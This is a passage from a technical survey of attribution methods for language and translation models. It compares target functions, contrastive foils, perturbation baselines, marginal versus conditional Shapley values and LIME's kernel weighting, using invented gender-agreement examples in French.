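$$\frac{e(y)\cdot e(y')}{\|e(y)\|\,\|e(y')\|}.$$

BERTScore works with one vector per token, and each vector reflects the token's context. Call them $h_i$ for the original and $h'_j$ for the new text. Every token is matched with the most similar token on the other side:

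$$R = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(h_i, h'_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y'|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(h_i, h'_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$R$ is low if the new text lacks something from the original, and $P$ is low if the new text contains something the original doesn't. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use $F$.

BARTScore has the same formula as the mean log probability, but an auxiliary model computes the probabilities, and it reads the new output instead of the source:

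$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{aux}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, y').$$

The last measure uses a model trained to judge whether one text entails, or follows from, another. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take the geometric mean of the probabilities that $y$ entails $y'$ and that $y'$ entails $y$, then convert it to log odds.

According to SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation*, the library approximates the log odds with a text similarity model when the model being explained returns only text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had to read the code to find out how. As they understand it, an auxiliary summarization model receives the new output and assigns log odds to the tokens of the original output. This method is nearly the same as BARTScore, and they include it in their comparison as SUMM.

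Because the model writes a new output each time, all these measures capture total effects. They should also handle synonyms more sensibly than SOCRAT does, since "Elle est heureuse" means nearly the same as "Elle est contente". But "Il est content" is close in meaning too. If a similarity model rated it at 0.95 (an invented figure) against 1 for an identical text, "She" would get a score of only 0.05, even though the gender in the translation has changed completely. An entailment model should do better on this pair, because "she is happy" does not imply "he is happy". With either method, the scores depend on both the translation model and the model comparing its outputs, so a weakness in the comparison model can be mistaken for a property of the translation model.

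### How much the choice changes the scores

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how closely the target functions agree. They computed scores for two tasks, summarizing 100 news articles from the XSUM collection with the model DistilBart and answering 200 questions about paragraphs from the SQuAD collection with Flan-T5-Large. For each pair of target functions, they calculated the rank correlation between the scores and averaged it over the examples.

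BARTScore and SUMM were nearly interchangeable, as expected from two similar formulas that used the same auxiliary model, and so were embedding similarity and BERTScore. The correlation between BERTScore and SUMM was 0.75 for summarization and 0.83 for question answering. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the choice of target function should be reconsidered for each task. This advice is sensible, but they also used different methods to turn the measurements into scores, a variant of LIME for the summaries and a variant of the Shapley value for the answers. The gap between 0.75 and 0.83 therefore can't be attributed to the task or the model alone.

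The mean log probability differed from all the text-based measures. It is the only measure that uses the explained model's own probabilities, so it reflects changes too small to alter the text. It is also the only one that keeps the original output fixed.

Disagreement between target functions doesn't show which is better, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues also drew deletion curves for the summaries, measuring the effect of the deletions by BERTScore, log probability and BARTScore. As expected, the log probability and BARTScore target functions generally did best on their own measures. But scores computed from log probabilities did well on all three, so they recommend log probabilities whenever the model provides them.

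This is good evidence that scoring with log probabilities identifies the parts of an article whose removal changes the summary, but weaker evidence about single words in a translation. The units were sentences and phrases, and each score covered a whole summary, so the experiment did not test the case in which teacher forcing hides the role of "She".

For systems that return only text, they suggest BERTScore as the closest substitute. Its ranking had the highest correlation with the log-probability ranking on the summaries, and it tied with SUMM on question answering. BERTScore came out ahead on the summaries even though SUMM had an advantage there, because SUMM's auxiliary model was DistilBart, the same model that wrote the summaries being explained. A user of a closed system would rarely have that option.

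### One word instead of another

A language model completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, note that ordinary attribution methods often give the highest score to the last word, "from". That word does explain why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next, but not why the verb is "barking". They propose to explain why the model produced this word, the target $y_t$, rather than a chosen alternative, the foil $y_f$. "Dog" gets a high score when the foil is "crying", and "stop" does when the foil is "walking".

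For leave-one-out, their contrastive score of unit $i$ is

$$\big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big],$$

where $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without unit $i$ and $q$ is the model's output for a word, such as its probability or its logit (the raw value that the model converts into a probability). This is ordinary leave-one-out with $q(y_t) - q(y_f)$ as the target function.

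For translation, Yin and Neubig score the source with the prefix held fixed and the prefix with the source held fixed, so both sets of scores measure direct effects. In one example, the source is "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today", the French so far is "J'ai commandé un nouveau vase et", and the next word is "il". The English "vase" scores high with or without a foil. When the foil is "elle", the French words "nouveau vase" also become important, and they determine the pronoun's gender, which the English word cannot do. In another example, scoring the choice of the formal "votre" over "ton" (both "your") highlights the formal "Vous" and "pouvez" earlier in the French sentence, while the scores without a foil highlight only English words. These are single examples, scored with a gradient method, and they mainly show that the results match what a French speaker would expect.

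Yin and Neubig's larger tests used English sentences with a known grammatical rule. For pronouns that must agree in gender with an earlier noun, they ranked the words by leave-one-out, with and without the foil, and noted the position of the first word that governs the agreement. In GPT-2, adding the foil raised the average of one divided by this position from 0.76 to 0.96, where 1 would mean that a relevant word always came first. For nouns directly preceded by the word they must agree with, adding the foil lowered the average from 0.60 to 0.36. Yin and Neubig found that for most methods the foil helps more when the relevant word is further away.

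Ten graduate students also guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% with leave-one-out scores and 64.6% with contrastive ones. The gain in the guessing test is small, and neither that test nor the grammar test measures faithfulness.

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, test faithfulness directly and find a flaw in the subtraction. They work with speech translation, where the input is a recording and the model has to choose, for example, between the Italian "curiosa" and "curioso" for a speaker who says "I was curious". When the target is far more probable than the foil, the foil's terms in the formula are tiny, and the contrastive score is almost the same as the ordinary one. They replace the difference with the target's share of the two probabilities,

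$$r(x) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x)}{p(y_t \mid x) + p(y_f \mid x)},$$

and score a part of the input by how much $r$ falls when they remove it. The earlier comparison of "She" and "Elle" used the same ratio.

The running example shows the difference, again with invented numbers. Suppose "contente" has a probability of 0.90 and "content" 0.02. Changing "She" to "He" while keeping the prefix fixed changes these probabilities to 0.85 and 0.06. Changing "happy" to "tired" instead gives 0.009 and 0.0002, since neither word translates "tired".

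| Change in the source | Score without a foil | Difference of probabilities | Share $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She" to "He" | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.044 |
| "happy" to "tired" | 0.891 | 0.871 | 0 |

"Happy" does not affect the choice between the feminine and masculine forms, as the last column correctly shows. But the difference of probabilities gives it nearly ten times the score of "She".

Conti and colleagues measured the same thing in real translations from English into French. Scores based on the difference had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary scores, so the foil hardly changed them, while scores based on the share had a correlation of 0.33. When they deleted the 2% of each recording that scored highest using the difference, the model produced neither form of the word in more than 80% of cases. When they deleted the top 20% using the share, it still produced one of the two forms in over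 30% of cases.

Deleting the top 5% by share turned over 70% of feminine forms into masculine ones. This counts only cases where the model still produced one of the two forms, so the rate over all cases is lower. The rate in the opposite direction levelled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that the masculine may be the model's default, in which case no part of the recording causes it and there is nothing to delete. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) also applies this method to speech translation and reports that deleting between 1% and 20% of the input changed the gender in 37–47% of examples. It bases its analysis mainly on those examples, which is prudent, but its conclusions therefore cover less than half of the data.

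The flaw belongs to subtracting raw probabilities and not to contrast as such. The share is a function of the log ratio alone,

$$r = \sigma\big(\log p(y_t) - \log p(y_f)\big),$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function from SOCRAT's regressions. A difference of log probabilities or of logits therefore also ignores changes that affect both words in the same proportion, and would give "happy" a zero in the table. Yin and Neubig's formula allows for logits. The recipe in Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* uses the difference between two output probabilities, so it is open to Conti and colleagues' objection.

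In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) use a different method to keep the target from dominating the foil. They run Kernel SHAP once for each, scale the two score vectors to the same norm, and subtract. But the scaling gives the foil equal weight however little it responds to the input, and the results are no longer Shapley values. In their test on SST-2 film reviews, an editing program guided by these scores had to replace an average of 44.1% of the words to change a fine-tuned model's verdict, compared with 44.6% when guided by random scores. Both averages include reviews on which the program gave up after replacing half the words. With contrastive leave-one-out, it needed to replace 35.5%. Kernel SHAP's sampling may have contributed to its poor result, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the scaling.

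Contrasting two words can go wrong when a word consists of several tokens. If the model writes "contente" as "content" followed by "e", the probability of the token "content" covers both the masculine word and the beginning of the feminine one. Conti and colleagues avoid counting this probability twice by requiring that the next token start a new word or be punctuation.

Using a foil also requires choosing one. The choice is obvious for gender or formality, but when the question is why a model translated a whole sentence as it did, there are countless possible foils, each with its own explanation.

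### Shapley values for many outputs at once

Shapley values divide up a single number, but a translation has many tokens. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove that a generalization that explains the tokens jointly cannot keep all the properties that define the Shapley value. In a joint explanation, the scores for "contente" would take those for "Elle" into account.

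Let $v(S)$ be a list of $m$ numbers, one for each output, when only the units in $S$ are present. They measure each number from its value with all units removed, so $v(\varnothing) = 0$. A method gives every unit $i$ a list of $m$ scores, $\phi_i(v)$. Biccari and colleagues require four things of it:

- Efficiency: the scores of all units add up to $v(D)$, separately for each output.
- Symmetry: two units that make the same difference to every set of other units get the same scores.
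- Dummy: a unit that never makes a difference gets zero for every output.
- Additivity: if $v$ is the sum of two such functions, its scores are the sums of their scores. (They state this for weighted sums as well.)

The only method that meets all four is to compute ordinary Shapley values for each output on its own:

$$\phi_i(v) = \big(\phi_i(v_1), \dots, \phi_i(v_m)\big).$$

The standard proof for a single output also works here and shows why. Take a function that equals some fixed list $c$ when all the units in a group $G$ are present, and zero otherwise. Units outside $G$ don't affect the result, so they get no credit. The units in $G$ are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share is $c/|G|$. This leaves no way to move credit from one output to another. Every possible $v$ is a sum of such functions, so by additivity its shares are also fully determined.

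The theorem still allows us to explain a sequence as a whole by first turning the output into one number and then computing that number's Shapley values. If the number is a sum or mean over tokens, then by additivity its Shapley values are the sum or mean of the columns. Monteiro Paes and colleagues rely on this when they add SHAP's scores for separate output tokens to get one score for each piece of input. BERTScore is not a weighted sum of token probabilities, so its Shapley values can't be recovered from the columns and must be calculated separately.

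Output words can depend on each other even when each has its own column. If the target function for "contente" comes from free generation, its column includes any influence "She" has through "Elle". The theorem restricts how a method may divide the credit once someone has chosen the target functions, and the choice between direct and total effects comes before the theorem applies.

It also assumes a fixed list of outputs. Teacher forcing supplies one, the tokens of the original translation, and SOCRAT supplies one by recording which original words reappear. The raw text of new translations provides no such list because the words and lengths vary. The problem doesn't arise in Biccari and colleagues' own experiments, which predict three fixed medical quantities, including a patient's age, from blood measurements and similar data.

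The theorem does not cover methods that violate any of the four requirements. Leave-one-out violates efficiency, as the earlier example showed, although it also treats each output separately. Biccari and colleagues say a method could couple the outputs by relaxing additivity or by requiring only a weighted total to add up. Its designer would then need another justification for the coupling, because the usual argument for Shapley values, that they alone satisfy the axioms, would no longer apply.

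## What takes the place of a removed word

A translation model always needs some input, so removing a word requires choosing what the model receives instead. This choice of baseline can change an attribution score as much as the choice of target function.

Take "She is happy" again, and let the model translate every altered sentence freely. The target function is the probability of "contente" when the translation reaches the adjective, which is 0.90 for the original sentence. (All the numbers are invented.)

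| In place of "She" | New source sentence | Probability of "contente" | Score of "She" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He" | He is happy | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| nothing | is happy | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "My sister" | My sister is happy | 0.88 | 0.02 |

None of these scores is a mistake. The first measures what would happen if the sentence were about a man, and the last measures what would happen if it were about a different woman. Deletion leaves the model to infer who is happy, and the score of 0.60 depends on what it infers.

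### The baseline as part of the definition

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, note that it makes no sense to ask how far an input is responsible for an output until someone has specified what the input would be instead. Writing the score as a formula makes this visible:

$$a_i = u(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q_i}\big[u(x')\big].$$

Here $q_i$ is the perturbation distribution, which assigns a probability to each altered sentence that can stand in for the original when unit $i$ is removed. Deletion puts all the probability on a single sentence. If $q_i$ instead gives "He" and "My sister" a probability of 0.5 each, the expected value is 0.45 and "She" scores 0.45.

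LIME and the Shapley value both require choosing what replaces the removed units, for every set $S$ of units that is kept. The value $u(S)$ is the expected value of the target function over inputs that keep the units in $S$ and fill in the rest by the chosen method, so a sentence's Shapley values are undefined until that method is chosen.

Deletion is the easiest baseline to use because it works with any system that accepts text. But it shortens the sentence and shifts the later words to earlier positions. Amara and colleagues point out that changing the number or position of tokens can affect an explanation directly, not only through the prediction, and they consider separating the two effects a major challenge.

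Replacing a word with a mask token or an unknown-word token keeps the input the same length. The language model BERT was trained to fill in mask tokens, but a translation model's training data may not have included any, and a commercial service may translate the token as ordinary text. A zero embedding, which replaces the word's vector with zeros, has a similar problem because it may not resemble the vector of any real word. It also requires access to the model's internals.

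A fixed alternative word, such as "He" for "She", keeps the sentence fluent and makes the comparison explicit. It is the input equivalent of an output foil, and someone also has to choose it. Sampling replacements from a language model automates this choice and averages over many alternatives, but the scores then also depend on which words that model tends to produce. Amara and colleagues regard how to replace a token as an open question.

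### Inputs unlike the training data

A model can behave differently on visibly altered inputs than on ordinary ones, so an explanation computed from altered inputs can mislead. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how unusual the altered inputs look for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model, and found that this depends on both the baseline and the model. They had fine-tuned one version to classify texts, and the other was an off-the-shelf version trained to follow instructions.

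They replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens in SST-2 film reviews, starting with the tokens that an attribution method scored highest. An altered review counted as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of a sample of 200 original reviews. About 1% of the originals therefore also meet this criterion. The table gives the range over six attribution methods.

| Replacement | Out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned model (%) | For the instruction-tuned model (%) |
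|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–3.4 | 97.3–100 |
| Mask token | 0–0.5 | 93.3–99.5 |
| Hiding the tokens from the attention mechanism | 0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–83.8 |
| Words written by an editor model | 0.4–2.4 | 0.7–10.9 |

For the instruction-tuned model, replacing words with mask or unknown-word tokens almost always produced out-of-distribution inputs. The effect of deletion depended heavily on which words were deleted: 81.4% of the shortened reviews were out-of-distribution when the words were selected by Kernel SHAP, compared with 19.9% for one of the gradient methods. A deletion curve for this model would therefore compare the two methods on inputs that are out-of-distribution at very different rates.

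The fine-tuned model detected hardly any of the replacements, though on news articles the rate reached 8.8% in one case. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are more resilient to corrupted inputs, but the measurement shows only that the fine-tuned model assigns similar probabilities to damaged and intact text. The model could do so and still classify the damaged text erratically. They themselves cite evidence that fine-tuning removes some of the general linguistic knowledge a model needs to detect odd text.

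The editor in the last row is a second language model used in their proposed test of faithfulness. They tried three editors, with between 1.4 and 6 billion parameters. In training, they hid 5% to 50% of a text's tokens and taught the editor to write out the complete text from the remaining tokens and the text's label.

1. The attribution method scores the tokens of a text, and the experimenter masks the top 10%.
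2. The editor receives the masked text with the label that the classifier ranked second, and fills the gaps to match that label.
3. If the classifier's verdict doesn't change, the experimenter masks another 10%, up to half of the text.

The attribution method that needs the fewest replacements counts as the most faithful. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the methods this way for each text, first using the editors and then using deletion, the two special tokens and hidden attention. For the fine-tuned model, all the replacements gave similar rankings. For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors agreed well with each other, while the other replacements produced low correlations. The choice of replacement can therefore change which attribution method looks best. The editors' agreement is encouraging, but they all learned by the same procedure and could share the same errors.

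As reported earlier, Kernel SHAP did little better than random scores on the SST-2 reviews. The result was much the same with the other two editors and on the other two datasets. On longer film reviews, the editor had to replace 44.0% of the tokens with Kernel SHAP and 43.8% with random scores, and on news articles it had to replace 44.0% with either. Leave-one-out needed far fewer replacements on the SST-2 reviews and changed 56.5% of the verdicts there, compared with 22.0% for Kernel SHAP and 22.5% for random scores. This version of leave-one-out replaces each word with zeros, so an unnatural baseline does not by itself make scores useless. With the instruction-tuned model, though, leave-one-out's lead over random scores on the SST-2 reviews shrank from about nine percentage points to four, and no method consistently beat random scores on the news articles.

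The test also depends on how good the editor is. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five ways of rewriting a text to change a BERT classifier's output. The methods based on large language models produced the most natural text but often failed to change the output. If an editor fails like this, the test counts the failure against the attribution method. Random scores tested with the same editor are a useful control because the editor's failures affect them too.

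All these tasks were label prediction, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh leave translation to future work. Their test requires a clear decision that can change and an obvious second choice. Translation offers neither unless the experimenter supplies a foil, such as the masculine adjective.

The harm from deletion also depends on how many words are removed. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT classifiers for film reviews, for inference between two sentences, and for questions about a paragraph. Deleting one word reduced accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points, while LIME's deletions, which remove half of the words on average, reduced it by 16 to 26 points. For classifiers, deletion is probably acceptable in leave-one-out, but LIME's inputs are a more serious problem. Even a single deletion is likely to do more harm to a translation model, because the model has to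 translate whatever is left. If the subject of a sentence is deleted, a classifier can still recognize "is happy" as positive, but a translation model has to choose a gender for the adjective in French.

An evaluation can avoid altered text by comparing a sentence with its translation. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) used multilingual models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They scored the words of each English example and of its Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French versions, then checked whether matching words got similar scores. The average rank correlation was 0.04 for LIME, 0.15 for a form of leave-one-out, 0.23 for Shapley values and 0.72 for the best gradient method.

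It isn't clear that altered inputs explain why perturbation methods did worse in this comparison. The best gradient method computes a vector for each word and uses the vector's length, which is never negative, as the word's score. When Zaman and Belinkov instead averaged the numbers in the vector, keeping their signs, the method's correlation dropped to 0.06. Perturbation scores also have signs, which may explain much of the gap.

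### Breaking or keeping the links between words

The words in a sentence are statistically related. In "She is happy with her job", the word "her" suggests that the subject is a woman. An experimenter who removes "She" must decide whether to choose a replacement that fits with "her" or to ignore that link. Researchers have argued about the same question for models that use tabular data, often describing it as a choice between being "true to the data" and "true to the model".

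Let $f$ be the model, $x_S$ the values of the features that stay, and $X_{\bar S}$ the features that the experimenter removes. The two options are

$$u_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad u_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The conditional version draws replacements that fit with the remaining features, while the marginal version draws them from the data as a whole, regardless of those features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, assuming for simplicity that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal version.

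Their main example has two features that are always equal, each 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and a model that returns the first and ignores the second. For the sentence above, suppose that "She" always occurs with "her" and "He" with "his", and that the model makes the adjective feminine exactly when the input has "She" rather than "He", ignoring "her". The output is 1 for this sentence and ½ on average, which leaves a difference of ½ to divide between the two words.

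With the marginal version, keeping only "her" leaves the expected output at ½, because the subject could still be either pronoun. "Her" therefore gets zero and "She" gets the full ½. With the conditional version, keeping only "her" makes it certain that the missing word is "She", so the expected output rises to 1. The Shapley value of "her" is then

$$\phi_{\text{her}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) + (1 - 1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{4},$$

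half of the credit for a word that the model ignores.

Janzing and colleagues base their choice on causality. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. Setting one input by hand does not change the others, so the right comparison draws the others from their usual distribution. This breaks the link between the kept and removed features but preserves the links among the removed ones.

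Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that the marginal version combines values from different examples and produces inputs that could never occur. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be meaningless.

Frye and colleagues tested this on 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. For 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. For the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to identify the outliers with perfect accuracy. An explanation of an outlier counted as correct if those five features got the five highest scores. Marginal Shapley values failed in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two-thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional ones failed far less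 often. The splicing used to compute the marginal values had itself created outliers, so the model detected an outlier even when the five odd features were absent.

This is a strong result for models that detect broken correlations, since a marginal baseline breaks correlations by design. It is weaker evidence about a model that uses one word and ignores another, because the conditional version fails in Janzing and colleagues' example of such a model.

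Frye and colleagues also argue that two models with the same outputs on all realistic data should get the same explanation, which only the conditional version guarantees. Someone who wants to know how a model works might reply that the two models compute different things, and that an explanation should show the difference. The conditional version describes the data as much as it describes the model. Frye and colleagues show that, for a perfect model, the conditional $u(S)$ becomes the probability of the correct answer given the features in $S$, which does not depend on how the model works. They confirmed the connection with a survey of drug use, predicting whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of these features, and the gains in accuracy from adding each feature agreed with the conditional scores.

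*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, in which the experimenter sets a feature by hand and also counts its indirect effects through other features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) explains that this requires a causal graph of the features. Such a graph is hard to specify for a sentence, since the writer of "She is happy with her job" presumably chose both pronouns because the subject is a woman.

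The marginal side has the better argument when the goal is to find out which word a translation model uses. Breaking a link between words can still leave a sensible sentence. "He is happy with her job" is less likely, but it is grammatical and a translator could easily meet it. Changing one word at a time like this shows whether the model takes the gender from "She" or from "her", and largely avoids Frye and colleagues' objection. Random substitution would not avoid it, because most random words in that position would produce gibberish.

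### Language models that restore the removed word

Using a language model to fill a gap from its context gives a conditional baseline, which has the weakness that Janzing and colleagues describe. Kim and colleagues proposed one such method, input marginalization, in 2020. It masks one word at a time, uses BERT to predict replacements, and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by their probabilities.

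The original word is usually among the replacements. If BERT gives it probability $r$, the score of unit $i$ as a difference in the target function becomes

$$a_i = (1-r)\,\big(u(x) - \bar u_{\text{other}}\big),$$

where $\bar u_{\text{other}}$ is the average over all the other replacements. Suppose a language model is 80% sure that the missing word in "___ is happy with her job" is "She", and that every other suggestion reduces the probability of "contente" from 0.90 to 0.02. "She" then scores $0.2 \times 0.88 = 0.176$. If the language model is 99% sure, the score is 0.009. The translation model is the same in both cases.

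Pham and colleagues found that BERT's first suggestion was often the original word. This happened for 49% of the words in the film reviews, 59% in the inference task and 65% in the longer question-answering texts. In those cases, BERT gave the word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. In a sentence about hot air balloons, it gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word's score was almost zero. The score stayed near zero with each of three sets of random classifier weights, so it did not reflect anything the classifier had learned. The problem was milder across all words in the film reviews, where randomizing the classifier's last layer reversed the sign of 62% of the scores, compared with 71% for leave-one-out with deletion.

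Pham and colleagues infer that if BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.81, the word's score can be at most 0.19. This limit is correct for a difference in probabilities, but input marginalization uses log odds, where a fall from 0.999 to 0.81 is still large. With log odds, a low score is guaranteed only for words that BERT predicts with near-certainty, like "hot".

Leaving the original word out of the average doesn't solve the problem. BERT's next suggestion for "hot" was "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001, so the method would have to rely on words that hardly fit. The more predictable a word is, the fewer natural replacements it has. This is especially concerning for translation because pronouns, articles and verb endings are often predictable from the rest of the sentence, and users need to examine them when asking about grammatical agreement.

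Kim and colleagues reported that their method, input marginalization, beat simpler baselines. Pham and colleagues reproduced the result but attributed it to the test, which measured deletion curves by replacing words with BERT's suggestions instead of deleting them. On the film reviews, the method that removed words the same way as the test scored better. When the test used BERT's replacements, the area under the curve was 0.492 for input marginalization and 0.507 for leave-one-out with deletion, where smaller is better. When the test deleted words, the areas were 0.473 for input marginalization and 0.424 for leave-one-out.

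They then retrained the classifier on texts without the highest-scoring words, and found no evidence that input marginalization was better than simple deletion. But LIME did benefit when BERT filled in the many words it removes. After retraining without the 30% of words that LIME scored highest, accuracy was 77.5% for ordinary LIME and 70.8% for LIME with BERT's infills, which suggests that the infills helped LIME find words that mattered more. The gain was smaller when they removed fewer words, and LIME's agreement with human highlights did not improve. Infilling seems most useful where deletion would do the most damage, though these results all come from classifiers.

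### Infilling with instructions

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) try to keep the text fluent while making sure the removed words really change. They keep LIME's regression but replace its deletions with text from a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments. For each altered input, LIME-LLM first selects which words to keep. The language model then writes exactly one new text, which must keep those words unchanged and replace the rest.

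The method produces only 20 such texts per explanation. In half of them, the language model has to choose words that preserve the classifier's predicted label. In the other half, it has to change the text towards a different label, and the prompt forbids synonyms of important words, so that "terrible" becomes "great" rather than "poor". The regression gives more weight to texts that resemble the original in both wording and meaning.

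Keeping the other words unchanged is a clear improvement on free paraphrasing, which can change syntax, tone and vocabulary together, making their effects hard to separate. SOCRAT's autoencoder has the same problem. Mihaila and colleagues compared their method with several others, including LLiMe, an earlier method that paraphrases freely. They used 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly: 50 film reviews, 50 hateful or offensive posts and 50 ungrammatical sentences.

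The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a word human annotators marked as important gets a higher score than an unmarked one. Chance level is 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

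LIME-LLM ranked first on all three tasks, even ahead of integrated gradients. On a second measure, which gives more weight to whether the highest-scoring words are the marked ones, integrated gradients did better on the reviews and the toxic posts.

Mihaila and colleagues describe these results as gains in fidelity, but agreement with human annotators measures plausibility. The distinction is especially important here because the language model may itself influence which words appear to matter. The label-changing half preferentially masks words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words. Those words are then missing when the prediction changes, so the regression tends to give them high scores. Some of the agreement with people may therefore come from how the method chooses and fills the gaps, and comparing its scores with human annotations can't measure how much.

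Mihaila and colleagues say that deletion gives no signal for ungrammatical sentences, but a method with no signal would score about 0.5, and LIME scored 0.255. Reversing the sign of its attributions would give 0.745, higher than any score in the table. LIME's attributions therefore seem to contain information, possibly with the wrong sign for this test, so the reported improvement of 135% over LIME is a poor guide to how much infilling helps. The results also contradict the claim that combining wording and meaning in the weights works best. Weighting by meaning alone did better on the reviews (0.697), and weighting by wording alone did better on the ungrammatical sentences (0.622).

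The method was not tested on models that generate text. It needs half of the infills to preserve the predicted label and half to change it, so applying it to translation would require a substitute for the labels. A user interested in gender could ask for some infills that keep the subject female and others that make it male. For "She is happy", this would produce sentences like "My sister is happy" and "He is happy", but the user would have to choose beforehand to vary gender.

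## What one score per word leaves out when the model is nonlinear

Even with a sensible target function and baseline, a method can lose information when it reduces many measurements to one score per word, as two sentences with feminine endings show.

"My sister Maria is happy" becomes "Ma sœur Maria est contente" in French. The English has two cues for the feminine ending of "contente", "sister" and "Maria", and either is enough to settle the gender. An experimenter can remove the first cue by replacing "sister" with "friend", and the second by replacing "Maria" with "Camille", a name for both men and women in France. With both replaced, the sentence is "My friend Camille is happy", and a model that defaults to the masculine will write "content".

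"Anna and Maria are happy" translates into French as "Anna et Maria sont contentes". French uses the feminine plural only for a group with no men in it, so both names must be women's names for the adjective to be "contentes". Replacing either "Anna" with "Paul" or "Maria" with "Marc" changes it to the masculine "contents".

The target function $u$ is again the feminine form's share of the combined probability of the two forms. The values are invented.

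| Cues left in the sentence | "My sister Maria" (either suffices) | "Anna and Maria" (both required) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first sentence behaves like the earlier example of "She" and "Elle". Leave-one-out gives each cue 0, and the Shapley value gives each 0.4. In the second sentence, leave-one-out gives each cue 0.8, but the Shapley values are still 0.4 because now only the cue added second has any effect. A linear fit that weights the four inputs equally also gives each cue 0.4 in both sentences.

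Shapley values give the same explanation for two sentences, even though changing one word would change the ending in only one of them. Leave-one-out scores differ between the two, so it helps to read both sets of scores together. Leave-one-out scores of zero next to large Shapley values are a sign of redundant cues.

Both patterns are common in language. A text about a woman usually marks her gender several times, in names, nouns and pronouns, and any one of them may be enough to show it. Idioms need several words together, so "He kicked the bucket" means that he died only if both "kicked" and "bucket" are there.

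Negation can make one score per word even more misleading. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) discusses the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where masking "never" changes a classifier's prediction from positive to negative. Methods with one score per word gave "never" and "fails" positive scores but did not show that the two words cancel each other out. In an idealized version, the probability of a positive prediction is 0.9 with both words or neither, and 0.1 with only one. Both words then have a Shapley value of zero, although deleting either one reverses the prediction.

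### How local LIME is on text

LIME handles nonlinearity by fitting a linear surrogate near the original input, where a curve should be close to straight. But removing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so even LIME's smallest perturbation of a text may be too large for a linear approximation.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what "near" means in LIME's standard software. An altered text that lacks $s$ of the original's $d$ distinct words gets the weight

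$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. The weight depends only on how many words are missing, so a sentence without "the" counts as just as close to the original as one without "not".

LIME's default neighbourhood is also wide. An input missing half its words still has a weight of 0.50. For a sentence of twenty distinct words, inputs missing at least five words carry about 60% of the total weight. The scores therefore mostly describe how the model treats badly shortened sentences.

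Narrowing the kernel changes the scores, sometimes drastically. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the score of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

They also derive formulas for the scores that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows. Applied to a twenty-word sentence in which only two cues matter, with the values from the first table, the formulas give roughly these scores for each cue:

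| Kernel width | Either cue suffices | Both cues required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Very large | 0.40 | 0.40 |

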